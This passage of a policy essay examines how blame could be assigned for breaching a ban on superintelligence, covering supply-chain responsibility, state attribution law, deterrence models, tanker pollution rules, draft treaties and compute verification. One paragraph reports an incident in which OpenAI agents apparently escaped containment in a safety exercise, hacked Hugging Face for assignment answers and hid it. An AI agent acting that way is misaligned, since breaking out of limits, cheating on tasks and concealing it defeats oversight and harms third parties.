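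Ignorance is a better excuse, but it has limits. To blame an executive, Thompson requires only that they knew mistakes of that kind were likely, not that they foresaw the particular one. He also advises critics to describe the wrong narrowly. Hardly anyone could be held responsible for all the environmental damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but investigators could identify the people who skipped the usual safety precautions. Similarly, nobody is responsible for the whole race to superintelligence, but only a few people could have decided to continue a particular training run after a warning.

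Thompson accepts that the harm may be greater than all the blame individuals deserve, which is one reason he wants organizations to name in advance the people who will be answerable. Investigators may also choose not to name anyone. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". An international inquiry into a national AI champion would face at least as much pressure not to name individuals.

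### From the chip to the finished model

A frontier model depends on a long chain of companies and at least one government. The table shows what each controls and how it might defend itself against blame.

| Participant | What it controls | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | The design of the chips and which customers get them | Most buyers use them lawfully |
| Manufacturer, such as TSMC in Taiwan | Whether anyone can have the chips in large numbers | It fills orders and never sees the training run |
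| Cloud provider | Who rents a cluster, and whether to cut them off | It respects its customers' privacy |
| Developer | The size and design of the run, when to stop it, and who gets the model | Its rivals were doing the same |
| Investor | Money, and sometimes seats on the board | It does not manage the research |
| Host state | Laws, permits, power supplies and export licenses | This was private business |
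| Anyone who builds on released weights | Further training and the final use | Someone else made the underlying model |

The participants with the most power to stop a run often know the least about it. TSMC could hold up most of the industry by refusing to make advanced chips, but it cannot tell which chips will end up in a forbidden project. The developer knows the most about the run and can also stop it, so it is the natural first target for blame. Some companies play several of these roles, which weakens their excuses. Google designs AI chips, owns data centers and develops models, so it could hardly claim that its cloud business did not know what its laboratory was doing.

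Releasing a model's weights spreads responsibility further. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a model released by an American company. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the law has not settled whether the American company is liable too. Tran is writing about compensation, which requires a victim and some harm. People can condemn a developer without either, but they would face the same disagreement over how far back responsibility extends. If someone turned released weights into a forbidden system, the original developer would have made that use possible without choosing it.

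### When a company's act becomes the state's

International investigators traced several chemical attacks in Syria to units of the country's air force. Because an air force is part of the state, this also settled whether Syria was legally responsible. Most leading AI laboratories, however, are private companies, and international law does not usually treat a private company's acts as its government's.

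The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its articles on state responsibility. *State-Owned Entities and Human Rights* examines the three most relevant to companies. A state is responsible for its organs, such as ministries and armed forces. It is also responsible for bodies that exercise governmental authority on its behalf, such as a private firm that runs a prison, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

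According to Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, a company counts as a body with governmental authority only if the state delegated a governmental power to it and the company was using that power at the time. State ownership alone is not enough. Commercial activity does not count, so a state-owned firm that trained a model to sell would probably fall outside this rule.

Control is also hard to prove. In the 1980s the United States financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for that support, but not for everything the contras did. To hold it responsible for the contras' violations, Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By this standard, subsidies, military contracts and a president's enthusiasm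 would not make a company's training run an act of the United States. The run would be an act of the United States if the government ordered it, even if the company also hoped to profit, but governments seldom publish such orders.

Critics can more easily blame a state for breaching its own duties than for the conduct of private firms. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, considered the argument that governments are not responsible for what private polluters emit. The court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies under its jurisdiction, so the question of attributing the polluters' conduct to the state does not arise. Under the standard of due diligence, a state breaches its duty if it fails to take all the measures in its power to prevent significant harm, but not merely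 because harm occurs.

The judges also considered an argument by some that, because many countries have contributed to climate change, it is difficult or impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The court disagreed, and said that an injured state may pursue one responsible state without pursuing the others. The injured state must prove damage to obtain reparation, but not to establish that another state acted wrongfully. This distinction matters for a rule meant to prevent harm that may be irreversible.

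If the same reasoning applied to superintelligence, critics could ask whether a government had tried to stop a project, without having to prove that it had ordered one. Whether it tried is much easier to find out, because laws and permits are mostly public and training runs are not. But countries have measured emissions and negotiated climate treaties for decades, and no comparable body of law covers superintelligence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which says that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious and irreversible harm. They accept that scientists disagree about the risk and that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Their case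 is reasonable, but an accused government could dispute that the duty exists. The Soviet Union could not easily have done that if it had been caught testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after it joined the 1963 treaty.

### Handing over the choice

A government might escape some blame, regardless of its legal responsibility, by leaving a decision to a company. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested how well delegating a decision shifts blame, in an experiment with students in Zurich. Each group of four had one player A, one player B and two player Cs. A could split 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving A and B 9 each and the Cs 1 each. A could also hand the choice to B, who could not refuse it. A randomly chosen C could then give up one point to take up to seven points from the other players.

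The table shows the average number of points the Cs took after an unfair split. In one variant, A could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40 percent chance of choosing the unfair split. In another, A could choose the fair split or delegate to B, but could not choose the unfair split directly.

| How the unfair split came about | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
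| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or delegate, and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to B cut A's punishment by more than two-thirds, but total punishment stayed about the same. The Cs took about 5.0 points from A and B together when A chose the unfair split, and about 5.3 when B did. Firms and governments that shared the work on a forbidden project might therefore together face as much condemnation as a single violator would, but those who began it could leave others to bear most of it.

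The As seem to have understood this, since only 17 percent of them delegated when the Cs could not punish anyone, compared with 56 percent when the Cs could. Delegating also earned A the most, an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. When other students played ten rounds, the Cs' pattern of punishment stayed the same, while the share of As who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

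Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments by how much each player's move raised the chance of an unfair split. In the main experiment, about 39 percent of games ended unfairly. Player A's decision to delegate barely changed that chance, raising it to 40 percent, whereas player B's choice of the unfair split raised it to 100 percent. This measure predicted punishment better than theories about unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. Under it, a chip designer that sold to thousands of customers would receive little blame, and a cloud provider that gave one developer the last large cluster it needed would receive much more.

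A laboratory might say that nobody chose a dangerous ability and that it emerged in training. This resembles the position of an A who left the result to the die. Such As still lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for As in the same variant who chose the unfair split themselves. People apparently expect someone to answer for a gamble when no other person made the final choice.

The participants were students playing for small sums, and the Cs knew exactly who had done what. B was also free to be fair, whereas a laboratory might be following orders. Real audiences would probably find it harder to see that a government had handed over the decision, so delegating would protect the government from blame even more.

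### Suspects who shield one another

Sometimes an audience knows that someone broke a rule but not who did it. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered that hackers were taking sensitive data from military networks. It first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a model of retaliation. In the model, at most one of several possible attackers gets an opportunity to strike, and it attacks if its gain outweighs the extra risk of punishment. The defender then sees an unreliable signal, which may miss a real attack, indicate one that never happened, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender wants to hit back only at the guilty, so it retaliates against a suspect only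 when it is sure enough that the suspect is guilty.

Suppose that someone has certainly attacked, and that the defender initially gives suspects A, B and C chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 of being responsible. It then finds a clue that points to A. Such a clue would turn up with a chance of 0.7 if A did it, and 0.15 if B or C did. The chance that A is guilty is now

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.14}{0.26} \approx 0.54.$$

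Now suppose that B and C become more aggressive, while A behaves as before. If each is 2.25 times as likely to attack as it used to be, the initial chances become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The same clue then gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.45 \times 0.15 + 0.45 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.07}{0.205} \approx 0.34.$$

A defender that retaliates when it is more than half sure would have punished A before, but would now do nothing. A knows this, so it has less reason to hold back. Its attacks then make B and C look slightly less suspicious, and all three attack more often. Baliga and colleagues prove that this escalation settles at a single level of aggression, because suspicion is relative. If all three doubled their attacks, none would look guiltier than the others.

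Attackers can try to shift blame onto others. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. A developer could try something similar by renting chips through a shell company in a country that people already distrust.

### When better detection backfires

Better detection usually helps the defender. In Baliga and colleagues' model, deterrence always improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, or catches more attacks without becoming worse at telling the attackers apart. But catching more attacks can weaken deterrence if the new evidence makes it harder to identify the attacker.

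In one example, Iran defends against possible attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of the attacks. One kind of signal makes Iran 76 percent sure that Israel attacked, and another can come only from a Saudi attack. Iran retaliates after either signal, which deters some attacks. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent.

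Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer be sure what the "Saudi" signal means, so it stops retaliating when it sees that signal. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking whenever it can. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so the "Israeli" signal also becomes too doubtful to act on. Iran ends up never retaliating, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack at every opportunity.

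Very strong evidence can also weaken deterrence, because its absence casts doubt on weaker evidence. Baliga and colleagues imagine that American officials discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding it would prove North Korea's guilt, but when it is missing, an attack from a North Korean server now looks more like a false alarm. The United States becomes less willing to retaliate after such attacks, and the chance that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third. Baliga gives a similar example about Russia in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018). Monitoring devices on AI chips could have the same effect. Once people expected a forbidden run to leave a record on the chips, they might dismiss a suspicious satellite photograph if no such record was found.

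These results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's detection is. If their behavior stayed the same, better information could only help.

### What carries over from retaliation to stigma

The model is about a victim deciding whether to strike back, while stigma depends on an audience that may have suffered no harm. The shielding effect should still carry over, because it comes from how people weigh evidence, not from the kind of punishment they are considering. If an audience wanted to condemn only the guilty, its confidence in A's guilt would also have fallen from 54 to 34 percent.

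Better detection is less certain to backfire in the same way. The model's defender has one standard of proof, but people in a worldwide audience have different standards, and some would condemn A on a 34 percent chance that it was guilty. Condemning the wrong company also has milder consequences for bystanders than bombing the wrong country. They might condemn all three suspects, but that would deter nobody, because A would lose as much by obeying the rule as by breaking it.

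The example also assumes a single culprit, so more suspicion of B means less of A. But several laboratories could simultaneously break a rule against seeking superintelligence, and proof of B's guilt would then not help clear A. Shielding would matter most when the evidence didn't identify the violator, such as a powerful model posted online anonymously. It would matter much less for a data center that everyone knew belonged to a particular company. Other violators could still help that company by making the breach seem normal, as Carnegie and Carson describe.

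### A short list of suspects

Blame may be easier to place than the long supply chain suggests, because few developers can train a model at the frontier. Finishing a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100-equivalents, assuming, as earlier, that each performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. For comparison, xAI's site in Memphis had about 200,000 chips. Epoch AI has also traced more than three-quarters of the leading AI chips to their owners.

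A clue is more useful when there are fewer suspects. Suppose there are $n$ equally likely suspects, and a clue pointing to A is again 0.7 / 0.15, or about 4.7, times as likely if A is guilty as if any other suspect is. After one clue, the chance that A is guilty is $4.7 / (4.7 + n - 1)$. The last column of the table shows the chance after a second, independent clue of the same strength.

| Suspects | A's guilt after one clue | A's guilt after two clues |
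|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 92% |
| 5 | 54% | 84% |
| 12 | 30% | 66% |
| 40 | 11% | 36% |

Two moderately good clues would probably persuade most people if there were five suspects, but they would leave a lot of doubt if there were twelve, Arnold's minimum count of laboratories in the United States alone. Not all of those laboratories could do the largest runs, though, so the realistic list of suspects for such a run would be shorter.

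The list of owners is of limited help, because owners rent out their chips and more than a fifth of the chips have no known owner. Most of the chips without a known owner are probably used for ordinary work, but a small fraction of them would be enough for a serious project. The list also leaves out developers with small clusters, as DeepSeek had, and better methods will let more of them catch up. Concentrated ownership therefore helps more in assigning blame for the largest runs than for a smaller run that catches up a few years later.

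The supply chain is even more concentrated further up. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Both companies are therefore useful to governments that want to limit the supply of chips, but they are not good targets for blame because they supply lawful and unlawful projects alike.

Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so a duty to prevent forbidden runs would fall mainly on those two governments. They would be easy to name if they did nothing, but Adler-Nissen's account suggests they may be powerful enough to ignore the shame.

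## Writing rules whose breach can be seen and pinned on someone

What a rule forbids partly determines how easily others can see a breach, attribute it and judge it deliberate. Negotiators can sometimes forbid a different act that is harder to hide without giving up the original aim. Governments did this with oil tankers, and the result is a useful guide to what a ban on superintelligence might say.

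### Two rules for oil tankers

Until the 1950s, after a tanker delivered its oil, the crew filled some of its cargo tanks with seawater to keep the empty ship stable and washed out the others. About 0.4 percent of the cargo clung to the tanks and mixed with the water, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) puts the loss at 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker. Together, tankers discharged at least a million tons a year.

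MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships, limits what captains may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge must leave no visible oil on the water. Farther out, a ship may release up to 60 liters of oil per mile. Over a voyage, it may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, which for Mitchell's average tanker is about 7 tons instead of 400.

MARPOL also requires equipment. Large tankers built before 1980 need either separate ballast tanks, which never carry oil, or a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Tankers built between 1980 and 1982 need the ballast tanks, and newer ones need both.

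On cost alone, one would expect shippers to keep the discharge limits and resist the equipment. Separate ballast tanks cost $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling of the leftover oil could save $17,000 a voyage. The oil and shipping industry did prefer the limits. Most shipping states objected to the equipment and accepted it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more.

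Yet Mitchell found in *Regime Design Matters* that compliance with the equipment rule was "dramatically higher". His book *Intentional oil pollution at sea* has a chapter on the other rule titled "Discharge Limits: A Failed Strategy". Shippers had strong economic reasons to break both rules, and both applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules. The $17,000 saving may have given independent tanker operators little incentive, because it went to the owner of the oil, who was often someone else.

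Captains could break the discharge limits with little risk of punishment. Crude oil floats a long way, so a slick on a beach showed that somebody had dumped oil but not which ship. To prove that a captain had exceeded 60 liters per mile, a patrol had to catch the ship at sea, and then only the ship's flag state could prosecute. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could have enforced the limit on total discharge per voyage, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue. But the exporting countries had little reason to look for violations that polluted other countries' beaches.

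Ballast tanks were much easier to check. An inspector could look for them in any port, or while the ship was still under construction. The ship had a known owner, who could hardly have left out $5 million worth of tanks by accident. An inspector could therefore establish the breach, the culprit and the intent without seeing any oil discharged. A port that found a violation could detain the ship, which immediately cost the owner money. There were also fewer opportunities to cheat, because an owner decided only once what to build, whereas a captain could dump oil on every voyage. Mitchell (1994) credits the reduction in discharges to rules that prevented most violations.

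Mitchell was studying compliance rather than stigma, and shipowners probably feared having their ships detained more than they feared disgrace. He also warns in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that anyone comparing treaties has to consider how the underlying problems differ. Tankers have to visit foreign ports, where other countries can inspect them, while a data center stays in its own country. But governments could record the chips inside it as they travel from a few factories to their buyers.

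### Four possible offenses

A ban on superintelligence could forbid seeking it, building a system with certain abilities, exceeding a compute limit, or running a large cluster or training run without declaring it. The ratings below are rough and assume that outsiders have no inspectors on site.

| Offense | Seeing it | Attributing it | Judging it deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking superintelligence | Poor, unless the developer announces it | Good if announced, otherwise poor | Poor without an announcement, and the whole case depends on it |
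| Building a system with listed abilities | Poor without access to the system | Fair, though several firms may have contributed | Poor, because abilities can surprise the developer |
| Exceeding a compute limit | Fair for the largest runs, poor for small ones | Fair, since the owner may have rented out the chips | Good, because developers plan their compute in advance |
| Failing to declare a cluster or run | Good for large clusters, poor for small ones and for single runs | Good for clusters, because the site has an owner | Good, especially after a reminder |

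The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the US bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, defines what it bans largely by a system's abilities. It bans superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, the bill lists six of these characteristics, beginning with the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Including funders helps with attribution, because an investor could not avoid blame by saying that it left the research to others.

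Reason objects that the bill would outlaw existing AI. It draws on the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are among the listed traits. Sanders and Casar may not see this as a flaw, because they want to pause advanced development anyway, but if existing models already broke the rule, a breach would look normal rather than shameful.

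Outsiders would also struggle to tell which systems had the trait. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Lawyers could argue for years over whether that "greatly" accelerates research. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. The current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so a narrower bill would still need a test outsiders could apply.

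### A limit and a register

In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rely mainly on quantities. They would rather limit what a trained system can do, but they use compute as a substitute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

| Quantity | Rule in the draft |
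|---|---|
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Governments must place the cluster in a declared, monitored facility |
| More than $10^{22}$ FLOP | Governments must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| More than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| More than $10^{24}$ FLOP in any training run | Prohibited |

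Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would own that many by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size would take 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. They assume about $10^{15}$ operations a second from each chip, which is optimistic. An undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore carry out a run that should have been reported, but would be very slow to complete a prohibited one.

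Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster in their territory and register its location and chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips.

The register changes what an accuser has to prove. If the only rule were a limit on training, an intelligence service that found a large data center would have proved little, because the chips might only be used to answer customers' questions. With a register, the service could check whether the site was listed. If it wasn't, and it held AI chips rather than cryptocurrency mining hardware, the owner would be in breach whatever the chips were used for.

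Concealment would then be the offense, and motive would matter much less. A company that hid 20,000 chips to protect trade secrets would have broken the same rule as one that hid them to build superintelligence. A company accused of seeking superintelligence could reasonably answer that it only wanted to sell office software, but that would not explain why its chips were missing from the register. It could still blame a clerical mistake, though that excuse would be less convincing if it had ignored a reminder.

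The draft also deals with intent more directly. Unauthorized development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This links the measurable offense to the treaty's first article, which forbids countries to seek superintelligence by any means. The presumption could settle the question of intent for the treaty's officials, but it can't make the public believe it. If a hospital slightly exceeded the limit while training a model to read X-rays, few people would think it was seeking superintelligence. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology, which would avoid some cases like this.

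The register would be hardest to enforce for small clusters. Scher and colleagues consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their limit of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller than the 10,000-chip clusters they think intelligence services could probably locate. National authorities would have to find the rest from sales records and interviews with technicians, and a government that wanted to cheat could search badly on purpose.

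One alternative is to register the largest sites first, starting with those above 100,000 chips and later lowering the threshold to 10,000. That would keep the rule mostly to sites that outsiders can see. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban made a similar choice when they left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect. But a gradual schedule would give governments more time to hide their chips.

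The moratorium on new data centers proposed in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would be easier to police, because neighbors can see a building site. But it would also block data centers intended for harmless purposes, and it would not affect existing ones.

### Liability without a guilty mind

Strict liability means someone is held responsible for an act without proof that they intended it or were careless. In many places, a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a minor breaks the law even if the customer looked thirty. Under a strict rule, a developer that exceeded the compute limit would be liable even if an engineer had miscounted.

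A strict rule could also cover acts that no person chose. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders, when he announced his bill, mentioned an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. An inquiry into intent might conclude that nobody at OpenAI had wanted this, but the company would still be responsible if the law made developers strictly liable for their systems' break-ins.

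Naming a responsible officer also makes a violation easier to attribute. In 1971, US inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain. The company's president, John Park, worked in Philadelphia and had left the problem to subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975 because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. Prosecutors did not have to work out which employee was most to blame.

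An AI law could require each developer to name an executive who would sign the declaration before a training run and answer for any breach. That would make it harder to shift blame by delegating, as students did in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. A company might pick a junior manager to take the punishment, so the law should also require that the named executive have the power to stop the run.

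MIRI's draft requires each government to "ensure" that every covered cluster in its territory is in a declared facility. Under the due diligence standard, a government that had done everything in its power to find these clusters would be excused for missing one. "Ensure" seems to require success, although a court might interpret it more leniently.

Strict liability makes a conviction easier to obtain but less damaging to a reputation. In Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe's model, people blame someone for an unintentional violation only if they think that person should and could have prevented it. The law can therefore convict people whom hardly anyone considers disgraceful, such as the defendant in United States v. Park, who was fined $250.

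The US bill's criminal penalties apply only to violations that are intentional or reckless. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. A 20-year sentence for a counting error would be hard to justify. It might be more workable to impose fines without proof of fault and reserve prison for people who knowingly or recklessly concealed a project.

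Fines of this kind appear in another US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill covers systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a company that deployed such a system without complying with a federal testing program would owe at least $1 million per day of violation. An accuser would only have to show that the system was in use and the company had not complied.

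### Keeping the letter and defeating the purpose

Rules about measurable things invite evasion, which Buzas (2017) defines in *Evading international law* as deliberately obeying the letter of a law while violating its purpose. He describes evasion as a false positive because it looks like genuine compliance but can have the same effect as a violation. He also warns that legality sometimes makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

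A developer could evade a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP by stopping at $9 \times 10^{23}$ and spending its money on better data and methods. An owner could spread 1,500 chips across a hundred buildings, with 15 in each. If critics accused either one of pursuing superintelligence, it would reply that it had followed the rules.

MIRI's draft is meant to close these gaps. It would forbid governments to break up clusters "to evade this requirement" and allow only approved training methods in runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP. But the ban on breaking up clusters depends on intent, since someone might also split one up to save on cooling, and the register was supposed to make intent less important.

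The equipment rule for tankers was harder to evade because separate ballast tanks kept most of the ballast water away from the oil. Even an owner who obeyed only to satisfy the inspector polluted less. A compute limit serves its purpose less reliably, because a better method can produce a more dangerous model with the same compute.

The limit would therefore have to change. Under the draft, the treaty's director-general could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council. Frequent revision makes sense for safety, but it makes violations harder to stigmatize. People have known since 1945 what a nuclear weapon is, and they are unlikely to develop strong feelings about a number that officials revise every year.

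The proposed limit is also lower than the training compute of models that people already use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded $10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate about $4 \times 10^{24}$ for DeepSeek-R1 and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone can download. A company caught slightly over the limit could truthfully say that the public had been using larger models for years. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for setting the limit so low, since nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, but that reason is harder to explain than the danger of a nuclear explosion.

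### Whether a technical offense can be shameful

The formula for expected stigma shows how much outrage a duty to declare would need. The earlier example gave a secret training run an expected stigma of 9 out of 100. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a duty to declare raises the chances that others will see the breach, attribute it and judge it deliberate to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.43.$$

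Failing to declare would then need to attract only about 21 points of condemnation to match the original expected stigma of 9, because $0.43 \times 21 \approx 9$. The violator would therefore be no better off even if the public cared only about a fifth as much about the missing declaration as about superintelligence itself. But if people cared equally about both, the expected stigma would be 43, still too little to deter the government in the earlier example, which valued the prize at 50.

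Lawyers distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them. Failing to register computer chips seems to be the second kind, but some technical offenses carry a stigma. The limit on alcohol in a driver's blood is an arbitrary number, yet a conviction for drunk driving can be deeply embarrassing. A driver who hits a cyclist may have done nothing wrong until he drives away, and then nearly everyone despises him. In both cases the offense is connected to something people already condemn: endangering others or leaving someone hurt in the road.

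Two nuclear cases suggest that governments react similarly. In 2005 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to report nuclear material and activities. Many of those activities would have been lawful if Iran had declared them. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions the following year. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council.

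There were good reasons to treat South Korea more gently, since its experiments involved tiny amounts of nuclear material and its government had disclosed them itself. But it was also an American ally, and few governments believed it was building a bomb. Failing to declare nuclear work did a country the most damage when other governments already suspected it of wanting a weapon.

Failing to declare an AI cluster would be shameful only if people thought that superintelligence was wrong and that the owner was probably trying to build it. Some people in the industry already object to superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the US bill. Its sponsors compare their proposed prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which may be an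 attempt to give superintelligence some of the same stigma. Even if that worked, governments would probably treat an undeclared cluster in a country they distrusted much as they treated Iran's nuclear program, and one in a friendly country more like South Korea's nuclear experiments.

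## What monitoring and disclosure could show, and what they would cost

A duty to declare chips and training runs is only useful if someone can check the declarations. Satellites and spies can find a large data center, but finding out what its chips are doing usually requires help from the developer or its government. For a violation to carry a stigma, the inspectors' findings also have to convince people who did not take part in the inspection.

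### Checking a declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and divides verification into four tasks. Two tasks check whether a developer's models came from the training it declared, and whether its declared models, data and code comply with the rules. The other two look for undeclared activity, first in known data centers and then in hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips.

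Suppose a company says that it trained a medical model on a particular dataset. A verifier could ask for copies of the model saved at intervals, repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training, and check whether the results match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes doing this in a data center that both sides trust not to leak the company's secrets. Even a perfect match would only show that the declaration was true. According to Baker and colleagues, how to write technical rules that prevent the dangers governments care about is a separate, unsolved problem.

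Finding unreported uses of a known data center is mostly bookkeeping. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and the verifier tries to match them to declared jobs. Small errors matter at this scale. If the verifier could account for only 95 percent of the chip-hours, a figure chosen for illustration, the rest would be enough for

$$0.05 \times (2.16 \times 10^8) \times 3600 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

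That is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than 15 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

Scher and Thiergart would rule out hidden sites by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at factories and declared data centers, then use cameras to check that none left. Sellers' own records are a weak substitute. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about claims that a customer called Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that he said he had been unaware of this. Earlier that year he had told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, a claim that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged.

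A violator will look for the violation that the verifier is least likely to catch. If the verifier had a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the violator would build a hidden site. Better sensors in the known data centers would not improve the chance of finding it.

### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

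| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of their work | Some versions are common, but a hostile state could probably get around them |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | Needs years of research and testing |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers check whether the declared jobs explain them | Needs years of research and testing |
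| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | In use for other purposes |

The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready because they need no new technology. Their weakness is that nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one speaks up is

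$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

With 20 people it is only 0.18. A government would therefore try to keep the team small and choose people it trusted. It could also frighten everyone at once, which would silence whistleblowers and make interviews less useful. That single threat would weaken at least two of the layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent".

Inspectors could also start with simple physical checks, such as counting chips and installing cameras. According to Scher and Thiergart, these checks could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in, whereas the vast majority of the methods in their survey need years of research first. One promising exception is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the building. Those chips could still be used to answer users'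 questions, but they could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could enforce this limit without reading the company's code, although they would need access to the site.

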